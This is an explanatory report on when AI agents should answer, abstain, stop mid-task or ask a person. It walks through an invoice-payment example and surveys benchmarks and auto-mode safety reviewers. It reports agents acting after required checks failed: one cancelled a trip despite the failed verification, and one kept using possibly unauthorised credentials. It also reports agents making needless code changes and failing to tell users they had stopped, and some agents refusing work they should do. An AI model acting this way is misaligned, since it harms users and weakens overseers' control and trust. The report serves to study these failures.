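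### Training the confidence instead

Che and colleagues remove abstention from training, so the model answers every question and keeps receiving useful rewards. It also produces a confidence score. One part of the reward is for a correct answer, and the other is highest when the confidence score matches the results. The operator applies a threshold only after training.

With this method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence score from the model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could state the same confidence in words.

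Training confidence can be thought of as training for every threshold at once. Tan and colleagues show that a well-designed confidence reward is a weighted sum of Kalai and colleagues' scores over all thresholds. Suppose the model reports confidence c. The reward treats it as having answered at every threshold t below c and abstained at every threshold above c. If each threshold has weight 2(1 − t), the sums are

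correct answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −c².

If the answer has a true probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when c equals p. That maximum is p², so the model earns more reward both by reporting its confidence accurately and by being right more often.

This training can also fail. When Moon trained OLMo 3 to state a calibrated confidence, two of the three models stated 29% confidence in about 99% of their answers. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which stated 14 different confidence levels. At 0.75, applying a threshold to those levels did better than always abstaining.

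### Deciding inside or outside the model

A model trained to abstain may have fewer errors than an outside threshold because it abstains on the right questions, or because the training also improved its answers. Zhang and colleagues separate these two effects by comparing methods at the same coverage. Suppose a model initially gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a method answers 70 and abstains on 30. If 24 of the abstentions replace wrong answers and the training corrects two more, 14 errors remain, and the risk is 14/70, or 20%. In general,

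risk = r/c − a − d(1 − c)/c,

where r is the original error rate, c is coverage, a is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered, and d is the share of abstentions that replace wrong answers.

Averaged over the three models and three question sets, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions replaced wrong answers. An external threshold on the original model did just as well, at 84.6%, with semantic entropy as the confidence score, but the figure was 59.5% with a cruder score. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its risk by 5.1 points.

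This suggested training the model only to answer correctly and then applying an outside threshold, an approach Zhang and colleagues call TAPS. For each method that trains abstention, the table compares average risk at that method's coverage. The outside thresholds use scores from a probe. UCPO, a newer method, adjusts its rewards during training to avoid constant abstention.

| Abstention training | Its risk | Threshold on the original model | Threshold after accuracy training (TAPS) |
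|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The evidence that TAPS does better than R-Tuning and UCPO is fairly strong, but its lead over TruthRL is much smaller. Across all three versions of TruthRL's reward, TAPS had a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. That lead came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, and TAPS was slightly worse on the other two models. TAPS has a clearer advantage in control, because an operator can move the threshold of a single model over the whole range of coverage. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, so the probe had to learn from the model's activations after that training. Zhang and colleagues tested only short factual questions and models of up to eight billion parameters, not agents.

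Mohamadi and colleagues' results suggest that the decision is better made inside the model than by an outside threshold. On competition maths, they compared models trained separately for each penalty with an outside threshold on a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the separately trained models scored higher at every other penalty, especially the largest. The researchers' explanation is that training for one penalty also changes the answers a model gives, while a threshold can only choose among existing answers. The threshold was applied to stated confidence, though, and using a probe instead might have narrowed the gap.

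Models trained for one penalty do poorly under another. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with no penalty scored 0.84 when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 under the 20-point penalty. An operator whose penalties change would need several such models or repeated training.

An outside threshold can also fail when the questions change or there is too little labelled data. When Moon calibrated a threshold on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, which asks about more obscure facts, the models answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. In a test on OLMo 3 at the same threshold, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat always abstaining, but 200 were enough.

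The harness can also undermine a model's abstentions by repeating the question. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with a penalty of 1, then gave it each logic puzzle up to 64 times until it answered. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but wrong or unusable ones rose from 3% to 7%. At the invoice company's prices, the same changes would bring in $90 from 15 more correct payments per 100 invoices, but cost $376 for four more wrong ones.

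For the invoice company, an outside threshold seems the better choice. If the price of a question falls to $1, the company can raise the threshold to 0.99 by changing one number in the harness. It can also state the threshold in the prompt, but only as advice, and it should test whether this makes the agent withhold good payments. If it trains its own model, it should train for correct payments and then refit the confidence score. The main drawback is that the harness can score a payment only after the agent has prepared it. This wastes at most ten cents of tokens on an invoice, but could waste far more on a job that takes hours.

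## Stopping a task that is already under way

During a long job, an agent may make an irreversible change before the result is scored against an outside threshold. It therefore also needs to know when to stop partway.

### How errors add up

If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 20 succeed about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so an agent that seems reliable at every step can still fail at nearly one job in five.

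An operator can work backwards from an error limit for the whole job to a limit for each step. Suppose it will accept an error in at most 4% of its 20-step jobs. An equal split allows each step an error rate of 0.2%. In 1,000 jobs, each step then goes wrong about twice, so the 20 steps produce about 40 errors. In the worst case, every error falls in a different job, and 40 jobs, or 4%, contain one. If some jobs contain several errors, fewer jobs are affected. The limit therefore holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they are, about 3.9% of jobs contain an error, so the operator loses little by planning for the worst case.

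Any split that adds up to 4% gives the same guarantee, so the company can give more of the allowance to the steps where accuracy is hardest to achieve. Suppose 18 of the steps are database searches and sums with an error rate of 0.05% each. Together they use 0.9%, which leaves 1.55% each for reading the document and matching it to an order.

If some errors do more harm than others, it is better to limit their total cost than their number. The company can multiply each step's error rate by the cost of an error and add up the results, again without assuming that the errors are independent. A step that makes a $94 mistake 0.1% of the time costs 9.4 cents a job, while one that makes a $2 mistake 1% of the time costs two cents. The step that sends the money therefore needs a much lower error rate than the step that files the receipt.

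Limits for single steps are more useful for planning than for testing. The company would need about 1,500 trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that one step has an error rate of at most 0.2%, but only 74 jobs without a failure to show that the whole job has a failure rate of at most 4%. Testing the whole job also gives the agent credit for correcting mistakes before they do harm.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

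*AgentAbstain* tests whether agents can tell tasks they should complete from tasks they should stop. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The agent can complete one task in each pair as requested. The other differs in a single detail that makes stopping or asking the user the right response. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25% on average.

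The table lists the eight kinds of detail that should make an agent stop, with the average score of the 17 models tested. An agent can spot the first five before it uses any tool, while the last three appear only during the work.

| Reason to stop | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary detail is missing | "Send the patient's record", without saying which patient | 51% |
| The request has several meanings | "Clean up my Gmail" | 39% |
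| The requirements contradict each other | Book the same cabin class and a different one | 33% |
| The stakes are high and the user may not have considered them | Post my salary details to the company's Slack channel | 36% |
| The tools can't do the job | Send a Slack message using only email tools | 67% |
| A necessary tool fails | The third of four tools always returns an error | 56% |
| The evidence conflicts | The user says the meeting is at 2 pm, the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |
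| The work reveals a risk | Files in a folder to be emptied have the label "do not delete" | 55% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 59.4%. The 17 models averaged 45.7%. Most were too ready to act. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1% of those they should have stopped. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the tasks it should have stopped. Each model tried each task only once, so differences of a few points mean little, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

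Being good at tasks did not make a model good at stopping. For a given model, the correlation between passing one half of a pair and passing the other averaged −0.10. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini were better at stopping than earlier ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at stopping. An operator who upgrades to a more capable model therefore can't assume it will stop more reliably.

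The models were also no more careful when a task would change something. In pairs where a model passed the task it should have done, it correctly stopped on the other task 57.2% of the time when that task involved a commit action and 58.6% of the time when it only required a report.

### Seeing the problem and carrying on

In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Models cancelled the flight, found that no suitable seat existed and then told the user, who was left without a flight. In a similar test task, seven models cancelled a booking before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other, which they could have noticed by reading the whole request first.

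Another user told the agent to cancel a trip only if a verification tool confirmed the traveller, but the tool always returned an error. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 tried it several times and stopped. GPT-5.5 tried it five times and cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 never called the tool. It confirmed the traveller from an account record instead, which may have been sensible but was not the check the user had asked for.

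When the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the agents' failures happened after a tool result had revealed it. In 23%, the agent never came across the reason, and in 3% it acted before it could have known.

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, found a similar gap. They altered command-line tasks to make them impossible, for instance by asking an agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. An agent using GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks (84.4%), but stopped properly and gave the right reason in only 26 (40.6%). They also cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

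Some agents need to be told that stopping counts as success. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 200 reports of bugs that developers had already fixed. The agents made needless changes to the code in 35% to 65% of cases. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone 60.5% of the time. This rate fell to 47.5% when the prompt included an instruction to reproduce the bug first, and rose to 88.5% when the prompt also said the model could abstain if there was nothing to fix.

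The same prompt did harm when a bug was only partly fixed. GPT-5.4 mini left the faulty code unchanged in 93.6% of these cases, compared with 77.3% under the plain prompt. *AgentAbstain*'s strictest instruction also had mixed effects. It told agents to check that a request was clear, consistent and achievable before acting, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 40.1% to 62.9%, but Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and its score fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it refused many more tasks it should have done.

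Chen and colleagues also had software search for a better harness, changing the prompts and control flow but not the model. When the search rewarded only correct stopping, the score on the impossible command-line tasks used in the search rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. But on 32 new pairs of customer-service tasks, a harness chosen in the same way stopped correctly no more often than before, and its success rate on the possible tasks fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. A harness chosen for both stopping and finishing kept its success rate at 59.4%. These figures are rough because each task was run only once, but they are a good reason to test any new instruction on tasks the agent should finish as well as on tasks it should stop.

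The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant improvement when they raised GPT-5.4 mini's effort from low to extra high. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that models were consistently better at recognising impossible tasks with reasoning turned on. They made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing tools that every successful run had used, and told nine models to judge, before starting, whether each task was possible. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of wrongly going ahead, at 23.5% of cases, and Qwen3.5-9B had the highest, at 73.9%.

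Dividing the work between two models may help more. When Cheng and colleagues compared designs, having one model plan and another carry out the plan cut the average rate of wrongly going ahead from 54.6% to 17.5%. But that rate covers only impossible tasks, so an agent that refused every task would score 0%.

### Read, verify, then commit

The cancelled flights suggest that the agent should first read everything relevant, then check that every later step is possible, and only then make changes, leaving the least reversible one until last.

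Suppose a supplier emails the invoice company to say it has a new bank account, and asks it to pay an outstanding invoice to that account. The agent could proceed as follows.

1. Read the whole request, the invoice, the supplier's record and the list of past and scheduled payments.
2. Verify that the invoice is unpaid, that the bank recognises the new account, that the agent has permission to edit the record and that a clerk is available.
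3. Get the clerk's approval for the new account and the payment, which the budget always requires. The clerk should phone the supplier on the number already in the record, because a fraudster could have written the one in the email.
4. Save the new details and keep a copy of the old ones.
5. Check again that nobody has paid the invoice in the meantime.
6. Make the payment.

If a problem appears in the first three steps, the agent hasn't changed anything yet. If one appears in the fourth or fifth, the agent can restore the old details. Only the payment is hard to reverse, and it comes after all the other steps are done. If the agent deleted the old details first and the bank then rejected the new account, the supplier would have no working account on record.

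Taking an irreversible step last helps more when a job has more steps. If four other steps each have a 1% chance of proving impossible, an agent that takes the irreversible step first will leave up to 4% of its jobs half done. If it takes that step last, it can abandon those jobs without lasting harm, as long as it can undo its earlier changes.

When a job has two steps that are hard to reverse, the agent should start with the one that leaves the user better off if the other fails. For example, it should book a traveller's new flight before cancelling the old one, provided the traveller accepts the risk of paying for both, because a traveller left without a ticket may be stranded.

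The fifth step is necessary because other people and programs keep working while the agent does. *AgentAbstain* doesn't test this, since nothing in its environments changes unless the agent changes it.

Because agents often carry on after seeing a problem, the harness should enforce the order of steps where it can. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes several systems that do this for software. One of them, SWE-Doctor, doesn't write a fix until it has a working test that reproduces the bug. The invoice harness similarly blocks a payment until the search for past payments and any required approval are complete.

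### Stopping in the middle of reasoning

Stopping is safest while the agent is still reasoning, because the agent has not yet changed anything outside itself. Stopping then also saves the tokens the remaining reasoning would have used. Davidov and colleagues treat the decision as an optimal-stopping problem, in which someone watches a process unfold and has to choose when to end it.

After each token, the model can continue or abstain. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns r, which the operator sets. V is the probability that the model's final answer will be correct, given what it has written so far. Finishing earns V on average, so the model can expect to earn more by abstaining whenever V is below r. If its estimates of V are accurate, this rule can't do worse on average than finishing every answer.

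The rule can still stop an agent too soon, because it compares stopping now with finishing unaided and leaves out the chance to stop later. On a scale from 0 for a wrong payment to 1 for a correct one, asking the clerk is worth 0.96 at the invoice company's prices, so an agent with 0.95 confidence would stop and ask at once. But in the earlier example, another round of reasoning on such an invoice was worth $1.50 before the cost of tokens, because the agent could still ask afterwards. Davidov and colleagues allow for this problem in their proofs, where a single check at a fixed point can beat their rule if answers that look bad early on sometimes recover before that point.

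A small probe estimated V from the model's activations at every token. It was trained on finished solutions, with every position in a solution labelled by whether the final answer was correct. Labelling intermediate answers would have been less useful, because a model can later abandon a correct one.

They tested the rule on two small models and compared it with methods that decide whether to abstain before the answer starts or at one fixed point. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition maths problems, Phi-3-mini was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the best alternative. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 91% in the same test, compared with 75% for the best alternative. On easier school problems, abstaining on 10% of the questions raised both models' accuracy from just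 under 90% to 92%.

Deciding from the question alone saves the most tokens, because the model never starts on the questions it rejects. The stopping rule kept 63% to 86% of that saving when the model abstained on 10% of problems, and 92% to 95% when it abstained on 90%. A probe trained on the easy problems also worked well on the hard ones. However, the tests used maths problems with no tools. An operator without access to the model's activations would have to use a token limit in the harness instead, which is cruder.

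### What developers ask of their models

Developers want agents to be cautious about consequences without stopping over every doubt. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. By that standard, an agent can name a file itself but should ask which patient's record to send. OpenAI's *Model Spec* also recommends limiting the impact of mistakes by staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. This favours raising a doubt before the first commit action, while the user can still decide what to do.

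Anthropic's constitution treats needless check-ins as a fault. Claude may exceed a task budget when stopping halfway through an action would do more harm than finishing it. An operator still has to decide which actions need a pause and what to do with a job that has already made changes.

### When stopping does more harm than finishing

The rule for acting assumed that leaving an invoice unpaid was worth zero. Once a job is half done, stopping may have a cost of its own. Call that cost H. Finishing is then better than stopping when

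pV − (1 − p)L > −H, which rearranges to p > (L − H) / (V + L).

As before, V is the value of a correct payment, L is the cost of a wrong one and p is the agent's confidence. Suppose the agent has already removed a supplier's old bank details, and stopping now would make another payment due that night fail, at a cost of $20. The minimum confidence the agent needs to finish then falls from 0.94 to 0.74. If the failed payment would cost $50, the minimum falls to 0.44.

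The agent may also be able to undo its changes. If restoring the old details costs only $1, then H is $1 and the threshold is 0.93, almost the same as before the job began. Finishing despite serious doubts makes sense only when the agent can neither undo its changes nor leave them as they are for long. If a clerk can answer before the damage occurs, the agent should ask, and the threshold stays at 0.96.

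The size of a possible mistake matters too. Suppose the agent suspects that the new account belongs to a fraudster, the invoice is for $20,000, and stopping would cost $50. The agent would need to be more than 99% sure that the account is legitimate to justify paying, so it should hold the payment and accept the $50 loss.

This formula could also reward an agent for starting before it has finished its checks, because the mess it creates lowers its threshold. The company should therefore require approvals and checks before the first change, and apply the lower threshold only to problems that the agent could not have found earlier. It should also count half-finished jobs separately, since a rising number would suggest that the agent is starting too soon.

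An agent that stops a task also has to tell the user. In *AgentAbstain*, agents held back the action but failed to tell the user in 17.8% of the runs where they should have stopped. If the job is half finished, a small problem can then become a large one. In the bank-details case, nobody would know that the supplier has no account on record. The agent should list what it has changed, what it has undone and what remains, and give the time by which someone has to act, which in this case is when the night's payments go out.

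## Asking a person or a stronger model

An agent that stops because it doubts a supplier's bank details can't finish until somebody answers its question. How soon it gets a useful answer depends on what it asks for and how much work it leaves the person.

### Information, judgement and permission

An agent asks for information when it lacks a fact, such as the discount agreed with the consultant by phone. It asks a person for judgement when it has the facts but they don't settle the matter. It asks for permission to find out whether it may do something it is able to do. An answer to one of these requests doesn't answer the others, so a clerk who confirms the consultant's discount hasn't approved a new bank account.

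| Request | Example | What the agent should include |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What discount did we agree with this consultant? | Where it has already looked, and how the answer will change the payment |
| Judgement | The goods came two days late. Should we pay in full or deduct the 5% the contract allows? | The options, the evidence for each and its own recommendation |
| Permission | May I pay $12,000 to the account this supplier gave us yesterday? | The exact action, the amount, the recipient and whether the company could get the money back |

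In each request, the agent should also give a deadline and say what it will do if nobody replies. If nobody replies about an invoice, for example, it should leave the invoice unpaid.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists the reasons Claude Code stops during real work. The most common, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which is a request for judgement. Another 13% were to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for credentials or access and 11% to get approval. A Claude model sorted the reasons, so the shares are approximate.

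A question is worth asking only if the person has the answer and the agent can't get it another way. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) had a model score questions on whether the task needed the answer, whether the user could supply it, and whether it was missing from the conversation and out of reach of the agent's tools. A second score measured how easy the question was to read and answer. Two annotators then compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. They judged the conversation with the worse combined score more tiring 75% of the time. The first score alone predicted their choice 73.6% of the time, while the number of words in the questions predicted it 56.7% of the time, little better than chance. An agent should therefore remove needless questions before it shortens the necessary ones.

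When an agent needs a judgement, asking about one disputed point instead of the whole file can help. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a reviewer who makes mistakes and gets tired. In their example, a person checks the product of two large tables of numbers. Five small random checks meet the error limits, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same effort does not. This result depends on assumed figures for how hard each check is. Each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting correct work, so splitting a review helps only if the parts are much easier than the whole.

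### A clerk who makes mistakes

A question to a clerk who is always right is worth $2. Now suppose the clerk is right with probability q, and the company makes a wrong payment whenever the clerk is wrong. In dollars, asking is then worth

6q − 94(1 − q) − 4 = 100q − 98.

Paying without asking is worth 100p − 94, where p is the agent's confidence. The agent should therefore pay without asking only when p is above both q − 0.04 and 0.94. Below 0.94, leaving the invoice unpaid is better than paying without asking.

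| Clerk's accuracy | Value of asking | Act alone above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 | 0.96 |
| 99% | $1 | 0.95 |
| 98% | $0 | 0.94 |
| 97% | −$1 | 0.94 |

If the answers are 98% accurate, paying $4 to ask about a doubtful invoice is no better than leaving it unpaid, and at 97% it is worse.

The company therefore has to know the clerk's accuracy to within about a percentage point. A hundred questions would produce about one error at 99% accuracy and two at 98%, so the company would need several weeks of results to tell the two rates apart. It should measure accuracy only on the doubtful invoices the agent asks about, because they are probably harder for the clerk too.

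### Which invoices get the hundred questions

Suppose the clerk is 99% accurate and can answer 100 questions a day. As with a perfect clerk, the agent should ask all 100 about invoices among the 240 at 0.90 or 0.70. Each question now gains $1 instead of $2, so the typical day is worth $3,660.

If the clerk can make mistakes, it also matters which of the 240 the agent asks about, because the clerk may be more reliable on some than on others. Suppose half of them lack a fact that the clerk knows firsthand, and the clerk is 99.5% accurate on these. For the other half, the clerk has to reread the same documents as the agent and is 98.5% accurate. A question is worth $1.50 in the first half and 50 cents in the second. If the agent asks only about the first half, its questions bring in $150, compared with an expected $100 if it chose at random.

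The clerk may also get tired. If accuracy falls from 99% on the first 50 questions to 97% on the next 50, the second batch loses the $50 that the first gained, so the limit should be 50 questions.

Before using a question, the agent can search for the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, calculate how quickly repeated searches lose their value. Let r be the chance that the records contain the fact, and s the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

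rs(1 − s)ᵏ / (1 − r + r(1 − s)ᵏ).

If r is 60% and s is 50%, the first search for the consultant's discount succeeds 30% of the time, the second 21% and the third 14%. The chance falls because each failure makes it more likely that nobody wrote the discount down. At $4 a question, a third search saves about 55 cents on average, so the agent should ask instead if the search costs more than that.

Wang and colleagues also consider several agents that send questions to the same person. An agent with other work to do may gain by asking early, because the person can answer while it continues, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The best question for the person to take first depends on what else is waiting, so scoring each agent's question separately can't always give the best order. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864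 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. Wang and colleagues assume that people always answer correctly, so an operator would have to adapt the method for a person who makes mistakes.

Limiting an agent's questions also has a downside. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. The measure of users' effort counts each question as one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to another if it is avoidable.

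| Limit per task | Reduction in users' effort | Points lost in task score | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

With no limit, the average score was 49.4 out of 100. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced users' effort by only 16%, so a company that needs a firm limit should enforce it in the harness.

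### Approval fatigue

People may also stop reading permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts asking permission for a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most of the actions were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users may also reject a plan just because they prefer another one.

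Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, tested how well people notice a dangerous request. It published the results in August 2026 to explain why it was making auto mode the default on several subscription plans. In auto mode, a model reviews each action and allows or blocks it in place of the user.

In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected only six that the reviewer allowed. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level.

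The testers worked in an artificial environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't harm their own projects. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Developers protecting their own databases might read more carefully. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points in a session. Still, even if the testers had caught three times as many commands, they would have missed more than half.

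Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because people who choose auto mode may do different work.

The automated reviewer also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in tests, an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. An agent asking for permission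 should therefore name the specific action and treat a yes as permission for that action only.

Anthropic and Cursor, which sells a rival coding agent, both try to avoid prompting the user each time an action is blocked. Their reviewers send the block back to the agent, which often finds a safer way to continue. Anthropic's Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

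The invoice company can use the same figures to help decide where to require approval. Suppose an approval costs $4 of the clerk's time, and the clerk catches bad payments only as often as the testers caught bad commands. If a bad payment loses $94, approval pays for itself only when more than 31% of requests are bad. With a reviewer that catches 89% of bad payments, the break-even point is about 5%. If a bad payment would send $20,000 to a fraudster, even the inattentive clerk's approval is worth its cost when one request in 680 is bad. This supports requiring approval only for the short list in the sample budget. The company could also occasionally plant a false change of bank details, with the payment disabled, to see whether the clerk notices.

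Samani and Atkeson give a similar example with a model as the reviewer. GPT-4 checked 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. The checks therefore prevented seven errors, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of 100 checks.

### How often agents ask in real use

Anthropic's February 2026 study of real use compared how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification with how often people interrupted it. Both happened more often on harder tasks, but the agent's questions increased faster. On the hardest tasks, Claude Code asked more than twice as often as people interrupted. Cosmic, a software company, gives the rates as 16.4% and 7.1% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user.

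The pattern suggests that Claude Code has some sense of when a task is difficult, but it doesn't show that the agent asked the right questions. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops. Interruptions are also a poor standard for comparison, because people interrupt for many reasons. In 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users interrupt more often than new ones, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, partly because they let more actions through without approving each one.

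Two invoice agents could each ask about 100 of the day's 1,000 invoices and get opposite results. If one asks about the doubtful invoices, it gains the company $100 with a 99% accurate clerk. The other loses $400 if it asks about invoices it is already 99% sure about, because it replaces payments worth $5 each with questions worth $1 each.

Zhang and colleagues found that models differed widely in how much they gained from asking questions on telephone-support tasks. GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and scored 5.5 points more than it did without asking. GPT-6 Astra asked an average of 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points.

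A better test deliberately leaves gaps in the instructions and counts how many the agent asks about. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used coding and database tasks in which three to five necessary details had been removed, made vague or contradicted. The agent could discover most of the gaps only after starting work. A simulated person supplied a missing detail if the agent's question was about it, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. The table shows results on the 150 database tasks, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

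| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

For three of the models, just over half of the questions were relevant, but these models asked about anywhere from 14% to 61% of the gaps. On the coding tasks, the best model solved only 9.4% of them when it had to ask. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that an agent couldn't fill by guessing or searching, so the drop is probably larger than it would be in ordinary work. Newer models have also replaced these four.

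### Methods for learning when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early method from robotics. KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps for a robot, adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and reads off the probability the model gives each option. It sets a cutoff using 400 practice scenarios with known answers. For a 90% success target, the cutoff is low enough that the right option clears it in about 90% of scenarios, with a small margin in case the sample is unrepresentative.

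In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose probability is above the cutoff. If one remains, it acts, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose among them. Suppose the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave", there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, and the cutoff is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.6 and the metal one 0.3, the robot asks which one to use. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.1, it picks up the plastic bowl without asking.

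KnowNo reached the success rates its users set with 10% to 24% less human help than the methods it was compared with. Its guarantee assumes that new scenarios resemble the practice ones and that the person always answers correctly. If the robot asks in half of all cases and the person chooses wrongly in 2% of those, success could fall one percentage point below the target. The method also doesn't account for the burden of each question, so an operator has to work out separately whether the help is worth that burden.

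Training can include a penalty for unhelpful questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, the model also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. With four gaps, a useful question therefore earns 0.3 plus 0.25, or 0.55, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance that the question is useful exceeds about 15%. An operator would want a larger penalty if answering questions were a heavy burden.

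The trained model asked about more of the gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of things to ask about. Each test set had only 30 tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

An agent can also review its questions without further training. Zhang and colleagues had the same model check each proposed question against a record of everything the user had already said. Under the same limit on questions, this reduced users' effort by another 13% with little loss in task score. The review removed 20% of the least useful questions but only 5% of the most useful. Without the record, it removed good and bad questions alike and made the results worse.

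An agent can also be trained to make better use of an expert. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It tries to correct itself first, and calls a human expert after more than three failures in a row at one step. A model trained by reinforcement learning then questions the expert and turns the replies into a plan. This raised success by 32% on tasks of normal difficulty and by nearly 70% on hard ones. The rule for when to ask was fixed, not learned. It suits a game, where a failed attempt does little harm. An agent that pays invoices can fail three times to read a blurred total, but it has to ask for help before it makes even one wrong payment.

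### Handing over to a stronger model

A stronger model is usually cheaper to consult than a person. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for a small model that can hand over its task partway through. Ignoring the cost of the small model's remaining work, it should hand over when its estimated chance of success falls below

q − γ/L,

where q is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ is the cost of handing over, and L is how much worse a wrong answer is than a right one. This is the same rule as for the fallible clerk, whose figures give 0.99 − 4/100 = 0.95.

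If a stronger model is right about 97% of doubtful invoices and costs 50 cents for each, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 96.5% sure. Handing an invoice to the model saves $2.50 on average, compared with $1 for a clerk who is 99% accurate but costs $4. The model would do worse on invoices like the consultant's, which depend on an unrecorded telephone call. If the model is right about only 90% of those, handing one to it loses $4.50 on average, so they should still go to the clerk.

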